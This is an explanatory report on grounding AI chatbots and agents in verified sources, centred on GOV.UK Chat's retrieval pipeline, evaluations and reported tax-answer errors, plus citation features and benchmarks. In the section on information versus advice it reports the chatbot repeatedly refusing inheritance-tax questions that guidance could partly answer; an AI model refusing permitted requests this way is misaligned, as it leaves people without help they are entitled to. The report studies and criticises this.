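# Grounding AI Agents in Verified Sources, and Why It Bears on Whether They Advise or Act

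## What grounding means and how advising differs from acting

Grounding an AI system means tying its output to identified outside sources, so that a reader can check each statement against them. The term is used mainly for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from a very large body of text and write new text in response to requests. Grounding matters most for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, such as searching the web or paying a bill. An agent that gets a refund policy wrong may give a customer wrong advice, or it may pay out the wrong sum itself.

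### Why a model needs sources

A language model that looks nothing up answers from memory, using patterns it learned in training. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

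Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on such errors. Any model that generates text can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, based on how probable the model makes them. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its error rate at this classification task. When facts follow no pattern, the model classifies them poorly if its training text barely covers them. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so models can score higher by guessing.

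*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites two further explanations. One is a proof that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. The other is that human raters, whose scores steer later training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Recent models still have large gaps in factual recall. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which tests such recall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in standings from 2026, at 68%. The other 32% includes questions the model declined as well as ones it got wrong.

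In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives the model both the question and the passages, from which it writes an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, describes this as a move from a closed-book to an open-book setting. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that named the method, adds the benefit that people can inspect the document collection and update what the system knows by replacing it. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, applies the method to official guidance.

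Access to sources can greatly reduce hallucination. In August 2025, OpenAI published hallucination rates on three factual tests for its GPT-5 models and three older ones. The highest rate was 37.7% with web browsing off and 5.7% with it on, though OpenAI reported browsing results for fewer models. Retrieval does not eliminate hallucination, however. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues extends to search-and-retrieval systems, and Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may follow its training data instead of the retrieved passage.

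### The attribution test

Deciding whether an answer is grounded requires a rule for when a source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called "attributable to identified sources". The system must provide a statement, *s*, and one or more passages, *P*. The statement passes if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

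The main example is a short encyclopedia paragraph on the musician George Harrison, which says that he was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out counts as grounded because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though the paragraph does not give it.

Such inferences need judgment. Suppose a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a system gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but a reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that the question is about the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each answer and took the majority view.

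Raters first see the answer without its source and decide whether they can tell what it means, since seeing the source could help them repair a vague answer. They then check every part of the answer against the source. The whole answer fails if any detail is unsupported, the wording is misleading, or important context is missing. Larger tests often replace the raters with a judge model, a second language model that checks whether the source supports the statement. These tests may report citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, and citation recall, the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations.

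Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality and truth of the source to other measures, so a grounded statement can be false. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation in its benchmark, which requires a model to keep to the document it receives even if outside knowledge conflicts with it.

### Grounded answers and accurate answers

An invented example shows how one of the two properties can be present without the other. A shop refunds unused goods returned within 30 days of delivery, and its current refund page gives that limit. An old page with a 60-day limit is still online. A customer asks the shop's chatbot how long they have to return a coat.

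| Possible answer | Source cited | Grounded? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Current refund page | Yes | Yes |
| 60 days | Old refund page | Yes | No |
| 30 days | None | No, ungrounded | Yes |
| 30 days, with free return postage | Current refund page, which contains nothing about postage | No, misgrounded | The page cannot settle it |

The 60-day answer passes the attribution test, but a customer who relies on it may lose the refund. The 30-day answer is correct, but without a source the customer can't easily verify it. The answer about postage may be the hardest to catch, because its link leads to a genuine page. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented source, which a reader can expose by looking for it.

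The labels "ungrounded" and "misgrounded" come from Magesh and colleagues, who use them more strictly. They apply the labels only to correct answers and require the cited document to be the law that governs the question. A case from the wrong jurisdiction makes an answer misgrounded even if the text of the case supports every word. In computer science, "grounded" usually means only that an answer is faithful to the source at hand. That looser sense is better for finding out what went wrong. The shop needs a better model or a check on its output if the model misread a good page, but it needs to take the page down if the model correctly read an outdated one.

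How well a model answers from memory is a poor guide to how well it keeps to a supplied document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested the two abilities separately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on answering from memory (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on keeping to the document (69.0% to 74.2%). Newer models have since replaced both, but the result is a good reason to measure grounding directly.

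A customer who means to act on an answer needs more than a match between statement and source. Six conditions must hold together:

1. The search finds the right source. Most retrieval systems rank documents by similarity of text, and a page about exchanges can look much like a page about refunds.
2. The source is authoritative and current.
3. The model reads the passage correctly, so that 30 days from delivery does not become 30 days from the order.
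4. The statement matches the passage and adds nothing to it.
5. The answer leaves out nothing decisive, such as an exception for sale goods.
6. The answer fits the person's circumstances. A coat from an outside seller on the shop's website may come under different terms.

The attribution test covers reading, matching and omission, but not the search, the standing of the source or the customer's situation. Verified sources are those whose origin, authority and currency someone has checked before the agent may use them. Using them helps with standing but cannot guarantee it. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer who checked only the status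 of the cited case would have found nothing wrong.

Small weaknesses compound across the six conditions. If, for illustration, each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 74% of the time. The combined figure would be higher if failures clustered on the same difficult questions. Still, a good score on any one condition is a poor guide to how often a customer gets an answer that is safe to use.

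### From informing to acting

The harm a wrong answer causes depends on what happens next. In an advisory role, an agent informs or recommends, and a person decides and acts. In a transactional role, the agent itself acts, for example by making a payment, making a booking or changing a record.

Several steps lie between advising and acting, and engineers have long graded automation this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for the remote operation of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, applies these levels to retail finance. At the lowest level, an agent summarises a product's terms.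 At intermediate levels, it builds a plan for switching products and asks for the customer's preferences, or prepares a transfer for approval. At the highest level, it executes approved actions and logs them for review.

These names describe the person, so they are awkward for tracing what the agent does. What follows describes the same progression in terms of the agent's work, using the invented shop as the example.

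| Step | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives the refund period | Decides what to do with it |
| Recommend | Suggests a refund over an exchange | Chooses and makes the request |
| Prepare for approval | Fills in the refund request | Approves or rejects it |
| Act within limits | Pays refunds up to £50 under the shop's rules | Sets the limit and handles larger claims |
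| Act freely | Pays whatever refunds its own assessment supports | Watches the results |

Informing and recommending are advisory, while acting, with or without limits, is transactional. Preparing an action for approval is borderline, since the agent does nearly all the work but nothing takes effect until a person agrees. Acting within limits and acting without them are separate steps here, but the published scales treat them as one level. Mills's highest level is an agent that operates within boundaries set in advance, whereas *ARC* describes the highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale as full autonomy, where the user can only monitor. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most agents are not fully autonomous.

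Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, not an automatic result of its capability. They illustrate this by taking one imagined agent, with the same model, tools and request, through all five levels of the scale. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. A program that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, but it can still do very little. Read-only access similarly limits what an agent can do in a bank or a shop, because it can look at an account but not change it.

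### The claim and its two assumptions

People deciding how much an agent may do could plausibly base that decision on how well it is grounded. On this view, an agent with unreliable sourcing may inform and recommend, but should carry out transactions only once its grounding improves. A customer who receives a doubtful answer about refunds can check the refund page before doing anything, but when an agent pays the refund itself, a mistake takes effect before anyone has checked.

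The argument assumes that people check advice, but checking it properly is slow. According to Magesh and colleagues, a lawyer has to open the cited document, read and understand it, assess its authority, and compare it with the statement it is supposed to support. Mills cautions that human oversight can weaken when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on a model's output. *Defining AI Agents* reports a risk of over-reliance even at the lowest level of autonomy, where the person nominally has the most control. Whether readers open sources at all is an empirical question. If they seldom do, keeping an agent in an advisory role offers much less protection than it seems to, and an approval button may offer little more.

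Some actions are hard to undo, as the argument also assumes, but others are easy to reverse. Mills expects financial firms to automate more where tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high in value or material to the customer. Advice can also be hard to undo. A customer who trusted the 60-day answer and came back on day 45 has missed the deadline, and the shop would have to make an exception to put that right. The shop can simply write off a £50 refund its agent paid by mistake. A sensible shop might therefore let a fallible agent pay small refunds before letting it answer questions about deadlines.

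## GOV.UK Chat: a government chatbot limited to official guidance

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using only guidance that departments publish on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built a first prototype in July 2023. It added the chatbot to the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Demand was strongest for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

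The chatbot gives users information but makes no decisions and takes no actions for them. Its sources are about as close to verified as sources can be, since the departments that run the services also write the pages. Its mistakes are therefore useful evidence of what can still go wrong when every source is official.

### How a question becomes an answer

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, asked the chatbot whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return, and reported the result in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Two documents from the Government Digital Service (GDS) describe how the chatbot processes such a question. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is an engineering account. *GOV.UK Chat* is the public record of the version that GDS tested in the app in 2025, so some of its details may have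 changed.

GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages. GDS filters them by metadata, the labels that describe each document, and removes the types that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. That left about 100,000 pages in 2025, and 80,000 at the launch, according to GDS. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the system receives the new version, which reduces the risk of quoting an old tax threshold.

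Software then splits the pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, each kept with the headings above it. If the software split the text every few hundred words instead, a £10,000 limit could end up in one passage and the heading that shows it applies to savings income in another.

The system first rejects any question containing a pattern typical of phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. A language model then classifies the question as a greeting, a request for advice, a question that guidance can answer, or another type, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user to clarify. A separate guardrail blocks inappropriate requests. This routing stops the system from making up an answer to a question that official guidance does not cover.

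The bank-interest question then goes to a semantic search. A second kind of model, an embedding model, has already turned every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It does the same to the question, and the search returns the closest passages. A user who writes "bank interest" can therefore find guidance about "savings income". A passage can be close in meaning without being authoritative, so GDS also re-ranks the results with weights for each type of document. This helps a current guide rank above, say, an old announcement about the same tax.

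The best passages then go to a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic. Each passage is in a fixed format and comes with its headings and a description of its page, so the model is less likely to apply it to the wrong subject. The model's instructions are to answer only from this guidance and ignore what it learned in training, which may be out of date. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the model should give a partial answer and point to the nearest relevant page.

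The model also identifies the guidance it used, and the app lists those pages under the answer. This prevents invented links but does not show which page supports which sentence, a problem that commercial citation features try to solve. Finally, another language model checks the finished answer for advice, unsuitable language or tone, and poor quality, and the system withholds any answer that fails. According to the public record, GDS measures groundedness in testing, but the description of this final live check does not mention it.

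When asked about £5,000 of interest, the chatbot correctly replied that people must register for a tax return if their savings income is over £10,000, and that £5,000 is below this. It added that other factors might still require a return, encouraged the user to check them, and briefly explained how the government otherwise collects the tax. LITRG judged the answer comprehensive and useful.

Most of these steps help meet the earlier conditions for a safe answer: finding the right source, checking its authority, reading it correctly and keeping to it. The steps offer much less protection against an answer that omits a decisive exception or does not fit the person's circumstances. A clarifying question helps with both, but only if the system detects that something is missing.

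### What a closed official collection can prevent

GOV.UK Chat searches only GOV.UK, so it would never retrieve a page with wrong information from elsewhere on the web. Earlier in 2026, search engines and AI-generated summaries gave businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax. Rees reports in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, traced the error to one website. Other sites had copied the error, social media had spread it further, and AI tools had then picked it up.

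Official pages can also mislead. In September 2026, the US government launched a comparable chatbot, America.gov, which promises answers only from official sources. In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, a reporter asked it in three different ways about the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive the vaccine in December 2025, but a federal judge paused that change in March 2026, which restored the recommendation. The chatbot followed the December page each time because its rule was to look to the agency in charge and then prefer the newest official source.

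Its answers were faithful to an official document but still wrong. GOV.UK Chat also gives weight to how current a page is, so it could face the same problem if a court suspended a rule before the department changed its guidance. The Government Digital Service acknowledges in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that the chatbot can only be as good as the content departments publish.

The closed collection also limits what the chatbot can cover. According to its privacy notice, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, it can't access separate government websites such as the Office for National Statistics site, online services such as the one for Universal Credit, or any personal data that people enter when they use a government service. It can therefore explain the rules for a benefit but can't look up a claim.

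### Six ways to score an answer

GDS set six evaluation criteria early in the chatbot's development and required each new version to improve at least one without making any other worse:

- **Groundedness:** the answer strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
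- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all necessary details.
- **Reliability:** the system performs consistently.
- **Reputational safety:** the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

The bank-interest answer shows why groundedness, accuracy and completeness need separate scores. If the chatbot had given only the £10,000 limit, its answer would have been grounded and accurate but incomplete, because someone with £5,000 of interest may have to file a return for another reason. A correct limit supplied from the model's memory would have been accurate but ungrounded, like the unsourced 30-day answer in the example of the invented shop.

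The scores also suggest different repairs. Poor groundedness suggests a problem with the model or its instructions. If an answer is grounded but inaccurate, the search may have returned the wrong passage. If it is grounded but incomplete, the search may have found too little, or the model may have left out part of what it was given.

GDS uses judge models to measure several of these qualities. It keeps sets of user questions paired with ideal answers, and its measures include factual precision and factual recall. Precision usually means the share of facts in an answer that are correct, and recall means the share of facts in the ideal answer that the chatbot's answer contains. Leaving out an exception lowers recall but not precision, so a test that checked only what the answer says would miss the omission.

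Because GDS checks facts against GOV.UK itself, an error on one of its pages could still pass.

### The pilots and the 90% figure

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots, which it describes in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). On the web, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In the app, 641 users asked 2,670 questions over four weeks.

For the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, analysed 576 surveys and traced 4,764 user journeys. They also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each and asked 15 to keep a diary for a week. For the app pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. Users also made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that all failed.

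The chatbot's measured accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics by March 2026. The Government Digital Service (GDS) credits both its own data scientists and advances in the underlying models, so the rise can't be attributed to better retrieval alone. In May, GDS reported the same level of performance in public use. Its August post, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), gave no new accuracy figure.

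For the 90% figure, subject experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. An answer that dealt correctly with two parts of a question but missed a third counted as inaccurate. According to Government Digital Service, the answers marked inaccurate often covered only part of the question. So not all of the one in ten answers that fell short were entirely false.

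An incomplete answer can still do harm, depending on which part is missing. GDS did not publish a breakdown of the 10% by topic or type of failure. A passport answer that leaves out a minor detail and a tax answer that leaves out the exception that creates a bill would each count as one failure.

The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. This answer rate had been a weak point on the web, where users sometimes phrased questions in ways the chatbot could not answer with confidence, so GDS added clarifying questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers users receive, about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer. The other 21% get no answer or a flawed one. The flawed answers matter more, because a person who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

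In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS lists only 45 responses to its app pilot survey, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. These ratings are also a weak guide to accuracy, because a user who receives a confident but incomplete answer has no reason to be dissatisfied until it causes trouble.

### Where official guidance still misled

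LITRG tested the chatbot on a range of common tax questions. It found several good answers, such as the one on bank interest, and some that could have cost people money.

One question was whether capital gains tax, which is charged on the gain from disposing of an asset, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot answered that it would not. It did not explain that the tax rules generally treat a gift as a disposal at market value. Suppose the owner paid £150,000 for the house and gives it away when it is worth £250,000. The owner receives no money but has a gain of £100,000 under the rules, and tax may be due on it. An owner who trusted the chatbot could give away the house and then face a tax bill with no sale proceeds to pay it.

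LITRG tested the chatbot from the outside, so it could not tell which step had failed. The search may have missed the passage on market value, or the model may have received it and left it out. Either way, the user would see a confident answer and official links.

The other problem concerned the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs and which the government recovers from those with higher incomes. In its test, LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay it. The chatbot began with an unqualified no. But repayment depends on total taxable income, and the threshold is £35,000, so another £3,000 of taxable income on top of the pension would put that person over it.

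The rest of the reply did suggest checking whether income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance. LITRG was concerned that many people would read only the first line.

Both cases show how an omission can be a grounding failure. Under the guidance, there is no charge if a person's total taxable income is within the limit. A pension of £33,000 does not establish that condition, because the person may have other income. Without the condition, the answer claims more than the source supports, even though its figures and link are right. In principle, the attribution test catches this, because answers that mislead or lack important context do not pass. A judge model that compares one sentence at a time with the source may well miss it.

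Other testers found similar gaps. The consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot about tax on rental income and reported the results in *Government launches AI chatbot*. The chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but not that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. It also omitted new digital record-keeping and reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When Which? asked about those rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail, with thresholds and dates, so its first answer had left out guidance that was in its collection.

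Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 rise from a salary of £99,000 would affect tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot said the user would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact there is a hard limit of £100,000. The rise would take the salary exactly to that limit, so the answer may have been right, but the reason was false and would mislead anyone expecting a larger raise. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, defended the chatbot as much more accurate than human staff.

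None of these tests disproves the 90% figure. LITRG thought accuracy was lower on its questions, but it published no score and noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. Neidle and Which? chose questions they knew were tricky. But an average across all topics could easily hide a weaker result on tax, which is one of the subjects people ask about most.

In March, before LITRG's test, GDS wrote that GOV.UK Chat, like all AI assistants, can make mistakes, and that users in its research liked the features that make it easy to double-check an answer at the source. The app gives a similar reminder when people first open the chatbot. The terms of use, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), go further and make users responsible for checking the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Which? points out that a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer still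 owes the correct tax.

Links protect well against a wrong number, because the reader can check it against the page, but less well against an omission, because nothing in the answer tells the reader what to look for. To discover the rule on market value, the person giving away the house would have to read all the guidance on gifts and recognise that the rule applied to them, which is close to the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Links also help only if people open them, which experiments on readers have tested.

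### How general chatbots handle the same questions

Many people will put these questions to a general chatbot instead. GDS states that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but its account of the pilots gives no figures for the comparison. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, and its partners built CitizenQuery-UK, a public test of general models. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test works.

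The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model use them to write questions and answers in the style of people seeking advice on online forums. Each question is attributed to an invented person of a given age, education, income and region. This produced 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers. They then tested 11 models on one part of the set, with a smaller sample for the four ChatGPT models. The models had no search tool, so they answered from memory.

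To score an answer, a program breaks it into separate claims, and a judge model decides which of them the expected answer supports. Suppose the expected answer contains four facts and the model makes six claims, three of them supported. Precision is 3/6, or 0.5. Recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The final score, called F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = (2 × 0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6

Recall cannot exceed 1, so supported claims beyond the number of facts in the expected answer do not raise it. The table gives results for five of the models when they received no example answers.

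| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude 4.5 Haiku but a lower mean, because a minority of very poor answers pulled its average down. A typical answer was good, but users had little warning of the bad ones. The models almost never declined to answer, whereas GOV.UK Chat left about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered.

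The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an answer is right, and they can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90%. This is true even though Majithia and colleagues checked a sample of 100 outputs by hand and found only minor disagreement with the judge. A mean of 0.87 is possible only if the judge accepted at least 77% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's claims on average, yet that model made about 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained, and the expected answers averaged only about 500 characters. The judge must have accepted many claims that overlapped or went beyond the reference.

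The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said a court order was required to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines what return it must file and when.

Newer tests have found similar weaknesses. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeatedly asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated figures as current, and several models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Retrieval from a current official collection directly addresses outdated figures, but it helps less with rules that vary from person to person, as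 the winter fuel answer showed.

### Information, advice and the move to action

GOV.UK Chat gives information and declines requests for advice. The difference is how much the answer depends on the individual. A published page can fully support a piece of information such as "The threshold is £35,000 of total taxable income", but no general guidance could support advice such as "You should give your sister the house this year", because that depends on the owner's income, other assets and wishes. The chatbot has no access to personal records, and GDS tells users not to enter personal data. Some people in the pilots wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their information, which the chatbot did not offer.

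The line between guidance and advice is hard to maintain in practice. Which? asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and received refusals, even after rewording the question. On one attempt the final check appears to have blocked a finished answer, since the chatbot replied that the response did not meet its content guidelines. Yet when LITRG described a particular pension in its question, the chatbot gave a personal answer, "No, you do not need to give it back", which to the pensioner is effectively advice. Neidle also objected that the chatbot gives the impression of providing advice.

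GOV.UK Chat seems to refuse questions based on how they sound. General guidance could answer part of a question about how to reduce a tax, but the question sounds like a request for advice. Asking whether a charge applies sounds like a request for a fact, although the answer depends on circumstances the user has not described. A safer rule would be to state the condition first and give a verdict only when the user has supplied everything it depends on.

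In December 2025, GDS nevertheless wrote that it was exploring simple transactions through the chatbot, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and ways to hand users over to departmental staff. An earlier government announcement, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, describes an agent that could change the address on a digital driving licence and register someone with a new doctor, and suggests a national rollout from late 2027. GDS was also piloting a separate AI assistant developed with Anthropic. In March 2026, Murray told Parliament that the pilot would end soon and be followed by an evaluation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

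The design work is at an early stage. Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* describes test environments in which an agent, with the user's permission, chooses from a fixed set of capabilities. Single actions include checking a car's roadworthiness test and registering its new owner. The designers are also considering a more careful mode, with extra verification and deliberate friction, for subjects such as retirement. Neither Kowalczyk nor the December post sets an accuracy score that the chatbot must reach before it may act.

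Registering a car's owner is riskier than checking its test result, because it changes a public record, while checking needs only read-only access. Read-only access could also make the chatbot's information safer. If it could look up a pensioner's total taxable income, with permission, it could settle the winter fuel question, which general guidance cannot. Changing an address may also be simpler than explaining capital gains tax, since the user supplies the new address and can confirm it before the change takes effect.

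## Citation features from Anthropic and Google: how a source gets attached to a sentence

GOV.UK Chat lists its sources under the whole answer, but Anthropic and Google each offer developers a feature that links individual statements to sources. The feature returns the model's answer with pointers, which are pieces of data that make these links. Anthropic's pointers lead to a passage and Google's lead to a web page, which affects how easily a reader can check the answer.

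### Anthropic's Citations

A developer using Anthropic's citation feature sends the model a question and the documents it may cite. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text, which suits lists and transcripts, and the software doesn't split these further. The model can't cite anything smaller than a sentence or block, but it can cite several neighbouring sentences together.

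In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When asked about the colours, the model returns an answer in pieces. The piece "the grass is green" comes with the document's number, the matching sentence and that sentence's character positions, 0 to 20. For a PDF, the citation gives page numbers instead of character positions.

With Anthropic's citation feature, the model writes each citation in a standard format, and software converts it into a position and a quotation. Anthropic states that the feature returns pointers only to documents and locations the developer supplied, which rules out invented sources. In Anthropic's own tests, the feature had higher citation precision and recall than instructions in a prompt.

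Some statements may not have a citation. Anthropic tells developers who extract values from a document to check that each value came with one. If the prompt asks for only structured data, the response may contain few citations or none. The model also can't cite images or scanned PDFs that contain no extractable text.

### Google's grounding with Search

With Google's feature, the developer sends a question and gives the model access to Google Search. According to Google's documentation, the model determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it generates one or more queries, processes the results and writes a response.

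The documentation's example question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The model answers in two sentences: Spain beat England 2-1, and this was Spain's record fourth title. One pointer links the first sentence to an Al Jazeera page, and another links the second to a page from UEFA, the tournament's organiser. In Google's other response format, a single sentence can point to both pages.

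The character positions in these pointers mark part of the answer, not part of the source. Each pointer gives the page's address and the site's name but no passage from the page. Google's sample code prints the label "Cited text" before the model's own sentence, whereas Anthropic's similarly named field contains the source's words. A developer who confused the two could present the model's sentence to users as a quotation from the source.

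| | Anthropic's Citations | Google's grounding with Search |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer sends | A question and documents | A question and access to search |
| Who chooses the sources | The developer | The search engine and the model |
| What the pointer contains | A location in the document and a quotation | A web address and the part of the answer it belongs to |
| What the reader still has to do | Compare the sentence with the quotation | Open the page, find the passage and compare |

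### A real passage and a wrong sentence

Suppose the invented shop's refund page begins, "We refund unused goods returned within 30 days of delivery." A customer asks about a coat, and the chatbot answers, "You can wear the coat for 30 days and still get your money back." The pointer gives characters 0 to 59 of the refund page, and the quotation is exact. The answer is still misgrounded, because the page covers only unused goods and a customer who wears the coat may lose the refund.

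An exact quotation makes this mistake easier to catch, because the word "unused" appears beside the claim. With only a link, the customer would have to open the page and find the rule. But a quotation can be too short. The software developer Simon Willison used Citations to summarise an article about language models. The summary stated that the "GPT-4 barrier" was completely broken, and the quotation beside it began, "I'm relieved that this has changed completely". A reader needs an earlier sentence from the article to know what "this" refers to.

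### Citing during or after writing

Developers can also ask a model to write its own references. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search, commonly produced broken links and invented titles. Giving the model numbered passages to cite reduces that risk, but, as *C²-Cite* (2026) points out, the method still depends on the model following the required format. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to end every sentence with exactly one citation. It broke the format in 10% of its answers to one set of questions and 30% to another.

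Another approach is to write the answer first and then find sources for it. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to compare this approach with citing sources while writing. They ran nearly all the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Their correctness score combines citation precision with a version of recall that measures the share of the dataset's expected citations the model found. The table compares the most advanced method of each kind.

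| Dataset | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, open questions with short sources | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite, questions on long documents | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS, scientific papers | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| FEVER, checking factual claims | 94% | 77% | 27% | 74% |

Two annotators from a university library also judged 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset. They found proper support for every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes work and during writing when individual claims need strict checking.

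That recommendation needs more evidence. The two methods in the table differ in more than timing, since one has the model reason step by step and the other searches repeatedly. The coverage figures are also hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage in almost the same way as recall, yet on FEVER the method that cites during writing had 88% recall and 27% coverage. They also say retrieval consistently improves results on every dataset, but on ALCE the simplest way of citing after writing scored 88% for correctness without retrieval and 34% with it.

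A second step can at least rule out invented sources. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a small model that finds the paper a scientific passage should cite. The model can take up to five actions to search and read, and must then choose a paper it has retrieved through Semantic Scholar, an academic index. The paper it chooses will therefore exist, though it may be the wrong one.

### Training a model to cite

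Two early systems learned from human feedback to cite sources. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. In both projects, people compared answers, and their preferences supplied the reward for training.

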